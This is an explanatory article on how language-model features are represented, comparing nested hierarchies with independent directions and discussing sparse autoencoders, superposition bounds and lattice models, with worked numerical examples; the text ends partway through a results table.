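# Nested hierarchies or independent directions: two models of neural network features and what each implies for finding them

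## Activations, features and sparse dictionaries

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers that the next layer uses. The list that a layer produces for one input, or for one token (a word or a piece of a word), is called an activation vector, and in a large language model it has thousands of entries. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent, such as whether the text is a question or whether it mentions an animal.

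Individual neurons, the single entries of the activation vector, are mostly poor units for interpreting language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and look instead for units that can involve many neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "mentions an animal". Its direction is the vector that its presence adds to the activation vector.

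Definitions of a feature vary in strictness. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text, so it exists whether or not any network represents it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, also want evidence that strengthening or suppressing a feature changes what the network does.

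### A vector as a sum of directions

Take a layer with only two neurons. Suppose the direction for "mentions an animal" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "is a question" is (0.8, −0.6). Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. The sentence "Is the dog asleep?" has both features; let the first be present with strength 2 and the second with strength 1. The activation vector is then

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1).

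We can recover each feature's strength by taking the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying entry by entry and adding. For the animal feature this gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and for the question feature 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. Because the feature directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features and is therefore polysemantic, but no information is lost.

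Perpendicular directions make this easy. If the question direction is instead (1, 0), the same sentence gives (2.2, 1.6). The dot product with the animal direction is now 2.6, which is 0.6 too high because the question feature adds to the measurement. This is called interference. Reading with a different vector, (0, 1.25), avoids interference because that vector is perpendicular to the new question direction, and its dot product with (2.2, 1.6) is exactly 2. Garg and colleagues make the same point with features for "cat" and "happy". The vector that a feature adds can differ from the vector that reads it out, but each reading vector must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions.

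### The linear representation hypothesis

The general form of this picture is the linear representation hypothesis. In the notation of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, it reads

f(x) = Az(x).

Here x is the input, and f(x) is its activation vector, which has one entry for each of the d neurons. The vector z(x) gives the strength of each of the M features in x, with a zero for any feature that is absent. A is a d × M matrix whose i-th column, aᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Multiplying A by z(x) scales each direction by the strength of its feature and adds the results. In the example above, d and M are both 2 and z(x) is (2, 1).

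Peng and colleagues call the features in this equation atomic. An atom is thus a hypothesised true feature of the network, with its direction, rather than a feature learned by some method. They also require z(x) to be sparse, with at most a small number k of nonzero entries on any one input.

In this hypothesis, "linear" describes how the network represents a feature, not how it computes one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the starting point for many later formulations, that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Deciding whether a text mentions an animal, for example, may take a great deal of computation. They were motivated partly by older work on word embeddings (vectors for single words), in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen".

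Researchers have not settled how far the hypothesis holds. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which directions best describe every concept, from a weak version, in which they suit only some. The weak version has good support. Simple linear classifiers recover many concepts from activation vectors, and adding a direction to the vector often changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. The strong version has known exceptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites the days of the week, which models can arrange in a circle within a two-dimensional plane.

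### More features than neurons

The equation allows M to exceed d. A layer with two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three or more features if their directions overlap. Representing more features than the activation vector has entries is called superposition. Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, but sparsity keeps the interference low because few features are active at once.

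*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Three directions of length 1 lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so each pair has a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Here it leaves 1, 0 and 0, the correct strengths. If two features are active at strength 1, the readings after ReLU are ½, ½ and 0, which identify the right features but give the wrong strengths. If all three are active at strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with none of the three features.

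Such collisions matter less when the features are rarer. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for two features that share a single neuron, one raising its value by 1 and the other lowering it by 1. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000, and the squared error summed over the two features averages 0.0002. Giving the neuron to one feature and ignoring the other gives an average error of 0.01, fifty times as much.

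Training alone can produce such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 artificial features into 5 neurons and then reconstruct them, with errors on some features counting more than errors on others. When all the features were always active, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

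A layer with thousands of neurons can represent a great many features. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of M features are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to k² log M is enough to read each feature with one dot product, to within a fixed error, and that nearly as many are necessary. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This result only establishes what is possible, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons, the usual evidence for it, can also arise without it, as they did in the first two-neuron example.

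### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition holds, features are hard to recover from activation vectors alone, because both A and z(x) are unknown and each input has more unknown strengths than there are neurons to measure them with. Sparsity makes the problem approachable, because only a few of the strengths can be nonzero for any one input. Neuroscientists and engineers had worked on such problems since the 1990s, calling the work dictionary learning. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues applied a simple version, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to a one-layer language model, and the method has since become a standard tool.

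An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units out of a large set. The units are called latents. Write h for the activation vector f(x), and n for the number of latents. The encoder turns h into a list of n activations, and the decoder turns that list back into a vector:

ẑ = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec ẑ + b_pre

Each row of W_enc is a reading vector for one latent. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset b_pre from the input, takes the dot product of each reading vector with the result, adds a learned bias from b_enc, and sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, sums the results, and adds b_pre back. So W_dec is the SAE's estimate of A, and ẑ is its estimate of z(x). The n directions together form the dictionary, and n is its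 size.

Training adjusts all these numbers so as to make the following loss small on average over a very large collection of activation vectors:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(ẑ₁ + ẑ₂ + … + ẑₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight relative to the first.

The penalty is the sum of the activations (written L1), although the quantity of interest is the number of active latents (L0). Activations of (3, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both sum to 4, but the first list has two active latents and the second has four. Training uses the sum because lowering an activation from 1.0 to 0.9 leaves the count unchanged, so the count provides no gradient to train on.

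With this substitution, an SAE could reduce the penalty without switching any latents off, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. Even then, the penalty pulls activations below their true values. Suppose one latent has exactly the right direction and its true strength is 2. If its activation is ẑ, the loss is (2 − ẑ)² + λẑ. This is smallest at ẑ = 2 − λ/2, so when λ is 0.4, the activation is 1.8.

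*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided both the substitution and the shrinkage with a top-k rule. The encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. The researcher chooses k, the number of active latents, which is commonly between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues. It is the same for every input, however many features the text has.

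Dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. A year later, Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. But a low loss does not prove that a dictionary contains the network's atoms. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active latent, without explaining anything, because it would have a direction for each vector.

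### Animal, mammal, dog

No term in the loss relates one latent to another. Reordering the latents doesn't change L, and L neither treats any latent as broader than the others nor requires one to be active before another can be. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes standard SAEs as treating features as an independent set. Training with such an objective produces a flat dictionary.

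Many concepts are nested, however. Here is how three features apply to four sentences, with 1 for present and 0 for absent:

| Sentence | animal | mammal | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barked. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The whale surfaced. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The sparrow sang. | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The kettle boiled. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These three features can produce only the four patterns in the table, rather than the eight that would be possible if they varied freely, because every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal. "Mammal" is the parent feature and "dog" is its child, which means that "dog" is active only when "mammal" is.

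On one view, animal, mammal and dog are three separate atoms, each with its own direction. A sentence about a dog adds all three, and the nesting shows up only in which atoms are active together. On the other view, the nesting is in the vectors. The vector for "dog" is the vector for "mammal" plus a difference vector that represents what separates dogs from other mammals, and the vector for "mammal" is built from "animal" in the same way. Both views can give the same total vector for a sentence. They differ on whether the feature "dog" is only the last vector added or the whole sum, and on whether a method that ignores the nesting will find it.

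According to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Park and colleagues showed that a language model's unembedding layer, the last step before it predicts a word, encodes hierarchical relations between concepts geometrically. In the ideal case, one direction would detect animals, another birds, and others narrower classes. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) confirms a geometry of this general kind in large language models, but finds that it does not require exactly perpendicular directions.

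The choice of view matters in practice because the structure a method assumes affects what it can find. Hindupur and colleagues showed this for SAEs in general. An SAE with a ReLU encoder can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates the activation vectors that have it from those that do not. A top-k SAE allows more flexible boundaries but uses the same number of latents for every input, so it works poorly when some concepts need more dimensions than others. In their experiments on artificial data and real activations, SAEs systematically missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues list hierarchical categories among the concepts that may not have flat boundaries.

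Someone who wants to monitor a model for any mention of an animal needs a latent that is active on all animals. A flat dictionary may instead have separate latents for dogs, whales and sparrows (feature splitting), or an "animal" latent that does not activate on dogs because a "dog" latent already includes its direction (feature absorption). Cao and colleagues blame both problems on the neglect of hierarchy, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that existing SAEs could not faithfully capture hierarchical concepts even in artificial data where the correct answer was known. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a flat dictionary will recover both parent and child features if it is large enough and has the right sparsity, and that the problems with nested features are specific to dictionaries of intermediate size.

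## What it means for features to be independent

Researchers who treat animal, mammal and dog as separate atoms often call features independent. The word can mean at least four things, and features can be independent in one sense but not another.

A set of directions is linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A layer with d neurons can have at most d linearly independent directions, so the full set of feature directions can't be linearly independent once features outnumber neurons. Elhage and colleagues define superposition as the case where the feature directions are not linearly independent. Small groups of directions can still be linearly independent, and sparse decoding relies on that. If every group of 2k directions is linearly independent, two inputs with at most k active features each can share an activation vector only if all their feature strengths match.

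Two directions of length 1 are nearly orthogonal if their dot product is close to zero. The number of directions that are all nearly orthogonal to each other can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, d, but some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound, a formula that Shi and colleagues review, implies that any million directions in 4,096 dimensions include a pair whose dot product has an absolute value of at least 0.016.

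Two features are statistically independent when learning that one is present in an input does not change the probability that the other is. This depends on the inputs rather than on the features' vectors. Parent and child features are statistically dependent by definition.

Finally, people may call features independent when they can read or change one without disturbing another. We can call this separability. The table compares the four properties in some small cases. In the table, "separable" means that one dot product per feature recovers that feature's strength.

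| Case | Linearly independent | Nearly orthogonal | Statistically independent | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" at (1, 0), "mammal" at (0, 1) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Two unrelated features at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Three unrelated features in a plane, at 120 degrees | no | no | yes | no |
| A million unrelated features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions | no | yes | yes | only if few are active at once |

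### Linear representation and linear accessibility

The last row is the closest to a language model, and Garg and colleagues worked out how few features must be active. They began by splitting the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the equation f(x) = Az(x). Linear accessibility means that each feature i also has a reading vector bᵢ, called a probe, whose dot product with the activation vector gives the feature's strength to within a fixed error ε:

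|bᵢ · f(x) − zᵢ(x)| < ε for every input x.

Earlier work often treated the two as equivalent. Elhage and colleagues, for example, listed accessibility among the benefits of linear representation, because a neuron in the next layer can then pick out a feature in a single step.

A feature can be linearly represented even if a linear probe can't recover it accurately. In the earlier example, two linearly represented features share one neuron, and each is active on 1% of inputs. Shi and colleagues calculate that a decoder with a ReLU explains about 99% of the variance in each feature. The best linear probe explains only 50%, however rare the features are, because half of the neuron's variance always comes from the other feature.

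### How many neurons the features need

Garg and colleagues then asked how many neurons a layer needs to store M features if at most k are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. They required the decoder to work on every such input. The number of neurons needed depends on which decoders they allowed.

If there is no restriction on the decoder, on the order of k log(M/k) neurons are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder picks, from all the lists of strengths that would produce the observed activation vector, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With a suitable matrix A, this recovers the strengths exactly. If the active features must also form a tree, even fewer neurons can be enough.

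With linear probes, the number of neurons that suffices rises to order k² log M. In the proof, the entries of A are chosen at random from 1/√d and −1/√d, which gives every direction length 1. Each direction also serves as its own probe. At most k active features can interfere with a reading, so the total error stays below ε if every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k. Overlaps between random directions shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so making them that small takes on the order of k²/ε² neurons. The additional factor of log M makes the bound hold for all pairs at once.

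Garg and colleagues' lower bound for linear probes is only slightly smaller, of order k² log(M/k) / log k. Its proof is harder because it has to cover probes that differ from the directions:

1. Arrange the dot products of all M probes with all M directions in a square table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the others should be small.
2. The table's rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d, because every probe and direction has d entries. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon implies that a table of low rank must have a large entry somewhere off the diagonal.
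3. Applied to smaller groups of features, the theorem implies that if d is too small, any M/(4k + 1) features include a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
4. By Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, there are then so many interfering pairs that at least one probe interferes with 2k or more features.
5. At least k of those features push the reading in the same direction. An input with exactly those k features active produces an error above ε.

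Here are the three formulas for some example values, using natural logarithms and omitting all constants:

| Features M | Active k | Any decoder, sufficient: k log(M/k) | Linear probes, necessary: k² log(M/k) / log k | Linear probes, sufficient: k² log M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 1 million | 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 184 | 800 | 2,072 |

These figures omit constants that depend on ε, so they show how the requirements grow, not actual neuron counts. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the requirement for an unrestricted decoder and quadruples the sufficient number for linear probes. Multiplying the total number of features by a thousand raises each figure by only 50 to 60%. The requirements therefore grow much faster with the number of features active at once than with the total number stored.

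Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probes does not help much. Garg and colleagues proved nearly the same lower bound for binary features, even when the probe only has to tell whether the feature is present. The encoder of a ReLU SAE is a set of such probes, so the same limit applies to it. A network that decodes its own activations in a more complicated way could, in principle, store features too densely for such an SAE to recover.

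These bounds are strict because they cover every combination of k features, including combinations that never occur in text. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee. If the directions are random and the set of active features is fixed in advance, on the order of k log M neurons are enough for linear probes to work with high probability.

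Both proofs give explicit constants, so we can compare them. With a million features, 10 of them active, an allowed error of 0.5, a 1% chance of failure and no noise, the construction by Garg and colleagues uses about 25,800 neurons and Vompa's formula gives about 1,530. With 100 active features, the figures are about 2.6 million and 15,300. The guarantee for all combinations is useless at 2.6 million neurons, since a million would be enough to give every feature its own.

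The weaker guarantee is probably closer to what a network needs, but it assumes that the directions are unrelated to which features occur together. Nested features may break this assumption. If the directions for "dog" and "mammal" overlap, they interfere every time a dog is mentioned, rather than only in rare cases.

### Directions and probes

Such an overlap does not by itself make the two features inseparable. The reading for feature i is

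bᵢ · f(x) = z₁(x)(bᵢ · a₁) + z₂(x)(bᵢ · a₂) + … + z_M(x)(bᵢ · a_M).

For this to equal zᵢ(x), the probe's dot product with the feature's own direction must be 1, and its dot product with every other feature's direction must be 0. The formula doesn't include dot products between feature directions, so the directions need not be nearly orthogonal to each other.

Garg and colleagues give a construction that takes this to an extreme. A version with two features and four neurons looks like this:

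- The directions are a₁ = (1, 0, 3, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1, 3, 0).
- The probes are b₁ = (1, 0, 0, 3) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0, 3).

The directions a₁ and a₂ are almost parallel, with a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) of 0.9. The cosine similarity between each direction and its own probe is only 0.1. But b₁ · a₁ = 1 and b₁ · a₂ = 0, and likewise b₂ · a₂ = 1 and b₂ · a₁ = 0, so each probe recovers its own feature exactly.

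This only works because the vectors are long. Garg and colleagues proved that if all directions and probes have length close to 1 and the allowed error is small, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's direction, and different features must have nearly orthogonal directions. But longer probes also magnify the error that comes from any part of the activation vector the features don't account for.

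Researchers have disagreed about whether an SAE's encoder or decoder weights give a feature's "true" direction. On this account, the decoder weights do, and there is no reason for the encoder weights to match them. This account also implies that a high cosine similarity between the directions for "mammal" and "dog" would not show that the network has merged the two features.

### Changing one feature at a time

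Researchers often change a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation vector, a method called steering. Adding s times aᵢ changes the reading of feature j by s(bⱼ · aᵢ). Within one layer, steering feature i therefore leaves the reading of feature j unchanged if bⱼ · aᵢ = 0, which is also the condition for reading feature j without interference from feature i. Later layers transform the vector nonlinearly, so steering one feature can still affect others there.

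In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs and linear probes on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most SAE latents responded to only one of the four concepts, although capturing a concept as fully as possible generally took about ten latents. But steering with the latent that best matched one concept often changed other concepts as well. The effects of different latents hardly interacted, so a latent can affect several concepts even when it doesn't interfere with other latents.

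The same experiments show how statistical dependence can make separable features harder to find. Mueller and colleagues made pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often in the data used to train the SAEs and probes. The probes identified the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5 and did worse at higher ones. The language models stayed the same, so only the task of finding the features became harder.

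### Why researchers assume independence

Independence is a useful working assumption because it lets researchers study a network piece by piece. This requires what Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, which means that a feature's meaning does not depend on the values of other features. Thirty features that can each be present or absent have more than a billion combinations. If the features are decomposable, thirty descriptions cover all of these combinations, so researchers don't have to keep the whole network in mind at once.

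Features can be decomposable without being statistically independent. "Mammal" can mean the same thing whether or not "dog" is also present, so Peng and colleagues give parents and children separate directions. However, their theorem that a network's atoms are unique assumes that every combination of k features occurs, which is impossible under strict nesting. The best-known geometric results in *Toy Models of Superposition* make a stronger assumption, that all features are statistically independent, equally important and equally sparse. Elhage and colleagues chose this case because it is easier to analyse, and they expected real networks to differ.

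### What the placement of directions adds

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that studying features one by one misses information carried by the placement of their directions. It imagines giving a colleague a list of 100 million features in a layer, each perfectly described in words. The colleague also learns that every activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present, and that any nearly orthogonal set of directions will do. According to the essay, the colleague could not build a layer that works as well as the original without also knowing how the original directions are placed.

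Its main example is the days of the week, arranged in a circle in calendar order. A list of seven separate entries omits that order, and random directions would lose it. On the circle, the same rotation takes any day to the next, which a later layer could use to calculate with dates. Providing the SAE's decoder matrix would reproduce this arrangement but explain no more than providing the network's weights.

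The essay also cites maps of SAE latents, in which related latents lie close together. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) measured this for an SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2b. It grouped the latents by how often they were active in the same stretch of text, and separately by how similar their directions were. The two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they would with shuffled labels. This rules out chance but does not mean the groupings were nearly identical.

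A possible reason is that overlap can be useful when features occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. The directions for the months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. No two of these directions were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance. "December" also raised the reading for "Christmas", which helped because the words often occur together. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words made the reconstruction of "Beatles" more accurate.

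These results weaken the objection somewhat, since a list of features together with their correlations would account for part of the placement. The Apollo Research essay raises this reply but leaves open whether an enormous table of correlations counts as understanding. Correlations also can't explain every case. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, using data in which no cities were correlated. Its vectors for the cities still contained a map of the country. Keeping only the part of the vectors that encoded the map coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that part lowered it to 22%. The placement of the cities represented the quantities the network used to calculate directions.

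All of this is consistent with the equation f(x) = Az(x), because the matrix A includes the placement of every direction. The objection applies to descriptions that list the features but ignore how A arranges them. The essay suggests that researchers may end up with a separate explanation for each pattern, a general theory of placement to add to superposition, or a new theory that replaces superposition. Its closest existing example of such an addition is a tree that connects broad latents in small dictionaries to the narrower ones they split into in larger dictionaries. Such a tree could describe animal, mammal and dog, but it is hard to see how it would explain the circle of days.

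## What it means for features to be nested

When researchers say "dog" is nested under "animal", they may be making a claim about when the features are active, about their vectors, about what the words mean, or about what happens when someone trains a larger dictionary. These four claims are often true together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the others.

### Four kinds of nesting

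Containment of activations means that the child is active only when its parent is. Latents in a trained SAE rarely meet this condition on every input, so researchers set a threshold. Cao and colleagues give the usual test as

(inputs on which parent and child are both active) / (inputs on which the child is active) > τ,

where the researcher chooses τ. The result depends on the inputs. In a collection of articles about Antarctica, "penguin" may be active only when "ice" is, but a collection of children's books would break the pattern.

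In geometric refinement, the child's vector is the parent's vector plus a difference vector. This is true of any two vectors, so the definition needs a further condition. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, require the difference vector to be perpendicular to the parent's vector. For example, the vectors for animal, mammal and dog could be (2, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1). The difference vectors are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each perpendicular to its parent's vector. The first entry, which is the component along the animal vector, is 2 for all three concepts, so making a concept more specific does not change how strongly its vector represents animal.

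This geometry can fit into few dimensions. Nguyen and colleagues also require the children of each parent to be equally far apart, and they prove that a tree with L levels and b children per parent then needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions. By their count, WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning, has 14 levels and at most 25 children per parent, so it needs at least 38 dimensions. They used vectors with 768 dimensions from CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in one space.

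Concepts can be related in meaning whether or not any network represents them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) covers both "is a" relations (tennis is a sport) and looser ones (a tennis racket is a specific aspect of tennis). The difference matters for activations because a text about a dog is also about an animal, since every dog is an animal, but a text can mention a wheel, which is part of a car, without mentioning a car.

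Finally, researchers can build a coarse-to-fine tree by comparing dictionaries of different sizes and linking each broad latent in a smaller dictionary to the narrower latents it splits into in a larger one. These links are between latents from different dictionaries, so they need not match any relation between features of the network.

### One kind without another

One latent can contain another even when their meanings are unrelated. A latent active on 95% of inputs will pass a 0.9 threshold as the parent of most unrelated latents. Cao and colleagues found a latent for words about time that contained one for "Republican" and "Democrat". Grandien and colleagues built hierarchies from latents that were active together in SAEs trained on CLIP's image vectors. One hierarchy placed angels under birds, probably because both have wings and feathers. Another placed swimming pools, fishing ponds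 and billiards tables under "pool", because CLIP had learned from captions that use the same word for all three.

Features can also be nested in meaning without their activations being nested. A model may be confident that a picture shows a racket without knowing whether the racket is for tennis or squash. Absorption can leave a child latent active without its parent, even for "is a" relations.

Containment does not guarantee geometric refinement. Suppose sentences about whales have the vector (0, 1) and sentences about dogs have (1, 0.5). "Dog" is active only when "mammal" is, but the difference between the vectors, (1, −0.5), is not perpendicular to (0, 1). Geometric refinement does not guarantee containment either. If "Christmas" has the vector (1, 0) and "December" has (1, 1), their difference, (0, 1), is perpendicular to (1, 0), but a text can mention either word without the other.

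Peng and colleagues give an example of a coarse-to-fine sequence without the other kinds of nesting. One latent in their dictionary of 4,096 latents was active on various uses of "transform". Its direction was roughly a mixture of the directions that a dictionary of 131,072 latents had for the word itself, the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers, mathematical transformations and change in general. Electrical transformers and the franchise are not kinds of each other, and they have no obvious common parent except the word. Containment also failed, because many texts that activated the "change" latent in the large dictionary did not activate the "transform" latent in the small one.

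### Nested features with perpendicular directions

Nested features can be represented linearly, and their directions can even be perpendicular, as those of "dog" and "mammal" were in an earlier example. Suppose that "animal" adds (1, 0) to the activation vector and "dog" adds (0, 1), which represents only what distinguishes dogs from other animals. A sentence about a sparrow then gives (1, 0), one about a dog gives (1, 1), and one about a kettle gives (0, 0), but no sentence gives (0, 1) because every dog is an animal.

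The activations are still strongly dependent. If 10% of sentences mention an animal and 2% mention a dog, the correlation between the two features is 0.43, and learning that a sentence mentions a dog raises the probability that it mentions an animal from 10% to 100%.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) states the same restriction for a lower level of the tree, where an activation vector that encodes "corgi" must also encode "dog". In the equation f(x) = Az(x), this restricts which lists of strengths z(x) can occur but does not restrict the directions in A.

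### Whether the "dog" direction contains "animal"

We could also have let "dog" add (1, 1), a vector that already includes the animal direction. Peng and colleagues give an identity that explains why activation vectors alone cannot decide between these descriptions. If child j is active only when parent i is, then for any λ ≥ 0 we can write

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ).

The right-hand side removes λ times the parent direction from the child direction and makes up for it by increasing the parent's strength. Suppose the sentence "The dog barked" has the activation vector (3, 1). Here are three ways to build it:

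| λ | "Animal" direction | "Dog" direction | "Animal" strength | "Dog" strength | Cosine similarity of the directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | 4 | 1 | −0.71 |

Each row adds up to (3, 1). In each row, the dog sentence activates both features, and a sentence about a sparrow, with vector (2, 0), activates only "animal". The three descriptions therefore match the data equally well and use the same number of active features. Scaling the directions to length 1 changes the features' strengths but not which sentences activate them.

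Without nesting, the descriptions would differ. Suppose "dog" were also active on "hot dog", without "animal". With λ = 0, the vector for that text would be (1, 1), which needs only the "dog" direction. With λ = 1, the same vector needs both directions, so "animal" becomes active on a text about food and the description is less sparse.

A negative λ moves the parent direction into the child direction, which is only sometimes possible. Starting from the first row, we could change the "dog" direction to (3, 1). "Dog" alone would then reconstruct the sentence's vector, and "animal" would be inactive. This is absorption, and earlier work studied the same identity as a possible cause of it. But a second dog sentence with the vector (2, 1) would need an "animal" strength of −1, which an SAE cannot produce. Peng and colleagues allow a child to be stronger than its parent, so they restrict the identity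 to λ ≥ 0.

The data do determine when each feature is active, the parent's direction and the child's probe, since (0, 1) gives the correct strength of "dog" in every row. They don't determine the child's direction or the parent's probe, which is (1, −1), (1, 0) or (1, 1) depending on the row. Whether the "dog" direction contains "animal" is therefore partly a choice of description, and we can't determine it from the cosine similarity between two nested directions. For the same reason, Peng and colleagues' theorem for nested features only guarantees recovery of which features are active on each input.

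Claims about total vectors can still be tested, because the identity doesn't change the totals. In this example, the dog sentence's total minus the sparrow sentence's total is (1, 1), which is not perpendicular to (2, 0), so geometric refinement fails under all three descriptions. A researcher could also add different candidate "dog" vectors to an activation vector and see how each one changes the activations in later layers.

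### Attributes that cut across a tree

In a tree, every node has at most one parent, and Nguyen and colleagues build this into their model. Some attributes don't fit this structure. Among mammals, dogs are commonly pets and wolves are wild, and among birds, canaries are commonly pets and eagles are wild. If a tree first divides animals into mammals and birds, "pet" has to appear under both, and nothing makes its two difference vectors equal. Dividing animals into pet and wild first creates the same problem for "mammal" and "bird".

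Separate directions avoid the repetition because one "pet" direction can serve both dogs and canaries. The difference in size grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes that combine freely need ten directions, whereas a tree that splits on one attribute per level has 2,046 nodes below the root.

A lattice keeps the nesting but allows a concept to have several parents. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, begins with attributes such as "has feathers" and "can hunt". Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, which together divide the space in two. A concept is the region in which all its attributes hold, so adding an attribute can only shrink the region. "Eagle" lies inside "bird" because eagles have all the attributes that define birds, plus others. "Pet mammal" lies inside both "pet" and "mammal". On this account,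 a flat list of directions is enough to produce nested concepts.

Any two concepts in a lattice also have a meet, the broadest concept that falls under both, and a join, the narrowest concept that covers both. Xiong proves that attribute directions with thresholds always produce a lattice, but so does any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes, even a random one. Researchers therefore need to test whether the lattice matches the real relations between concepts.

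Xiong tested this on five domains from WordNet with three language models:

1. GPT-4o, another language model, proposed attributes for each domain and labelled which objects have them.
2. Each object's vector was the average of the model's last-layer vectors for its synonyms.
3. For each attribute, a standard statistical method found the direction that best separated objects with the attribute from those without it. The threshold was halfway between the averages of the two groups.
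4. A concept's profile was its list of scores on all attribute directions, scaled to length 1.

To test whether concept A falls under concept B, Xiong compared their profiles with the formula

Inclusion(A in B) = Σ φ(Bₘ) σ(Aₘ) / Σ φ(Bₘ),

where Aₘ and Bₘ are the scores on attribute m, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and φ(t) = log(1 + e^t). This is an average of how well A satisfies each attribute, with more weight on the attributes that are prominent in B. Suppose the only attributes are "has feathers" and "can hunt", with scores of (0.71, −0.71) for "bird" and (0.71, 0.71) for "eagle". Then "eagle" falls under "bird" with a score of 0.67, and "bird" falls under "eagle" with a score of only 0.50.

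The table gives the results as F1 scores in percent. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found.

| Domain | Attributes: Llama 3.1 8B | Attributes: Gemma 7B | Attributes: Mistral 7B | "Is a": Llama 3.1 8B | "Is a": Gemma 7B | "Is a": Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 77.1 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
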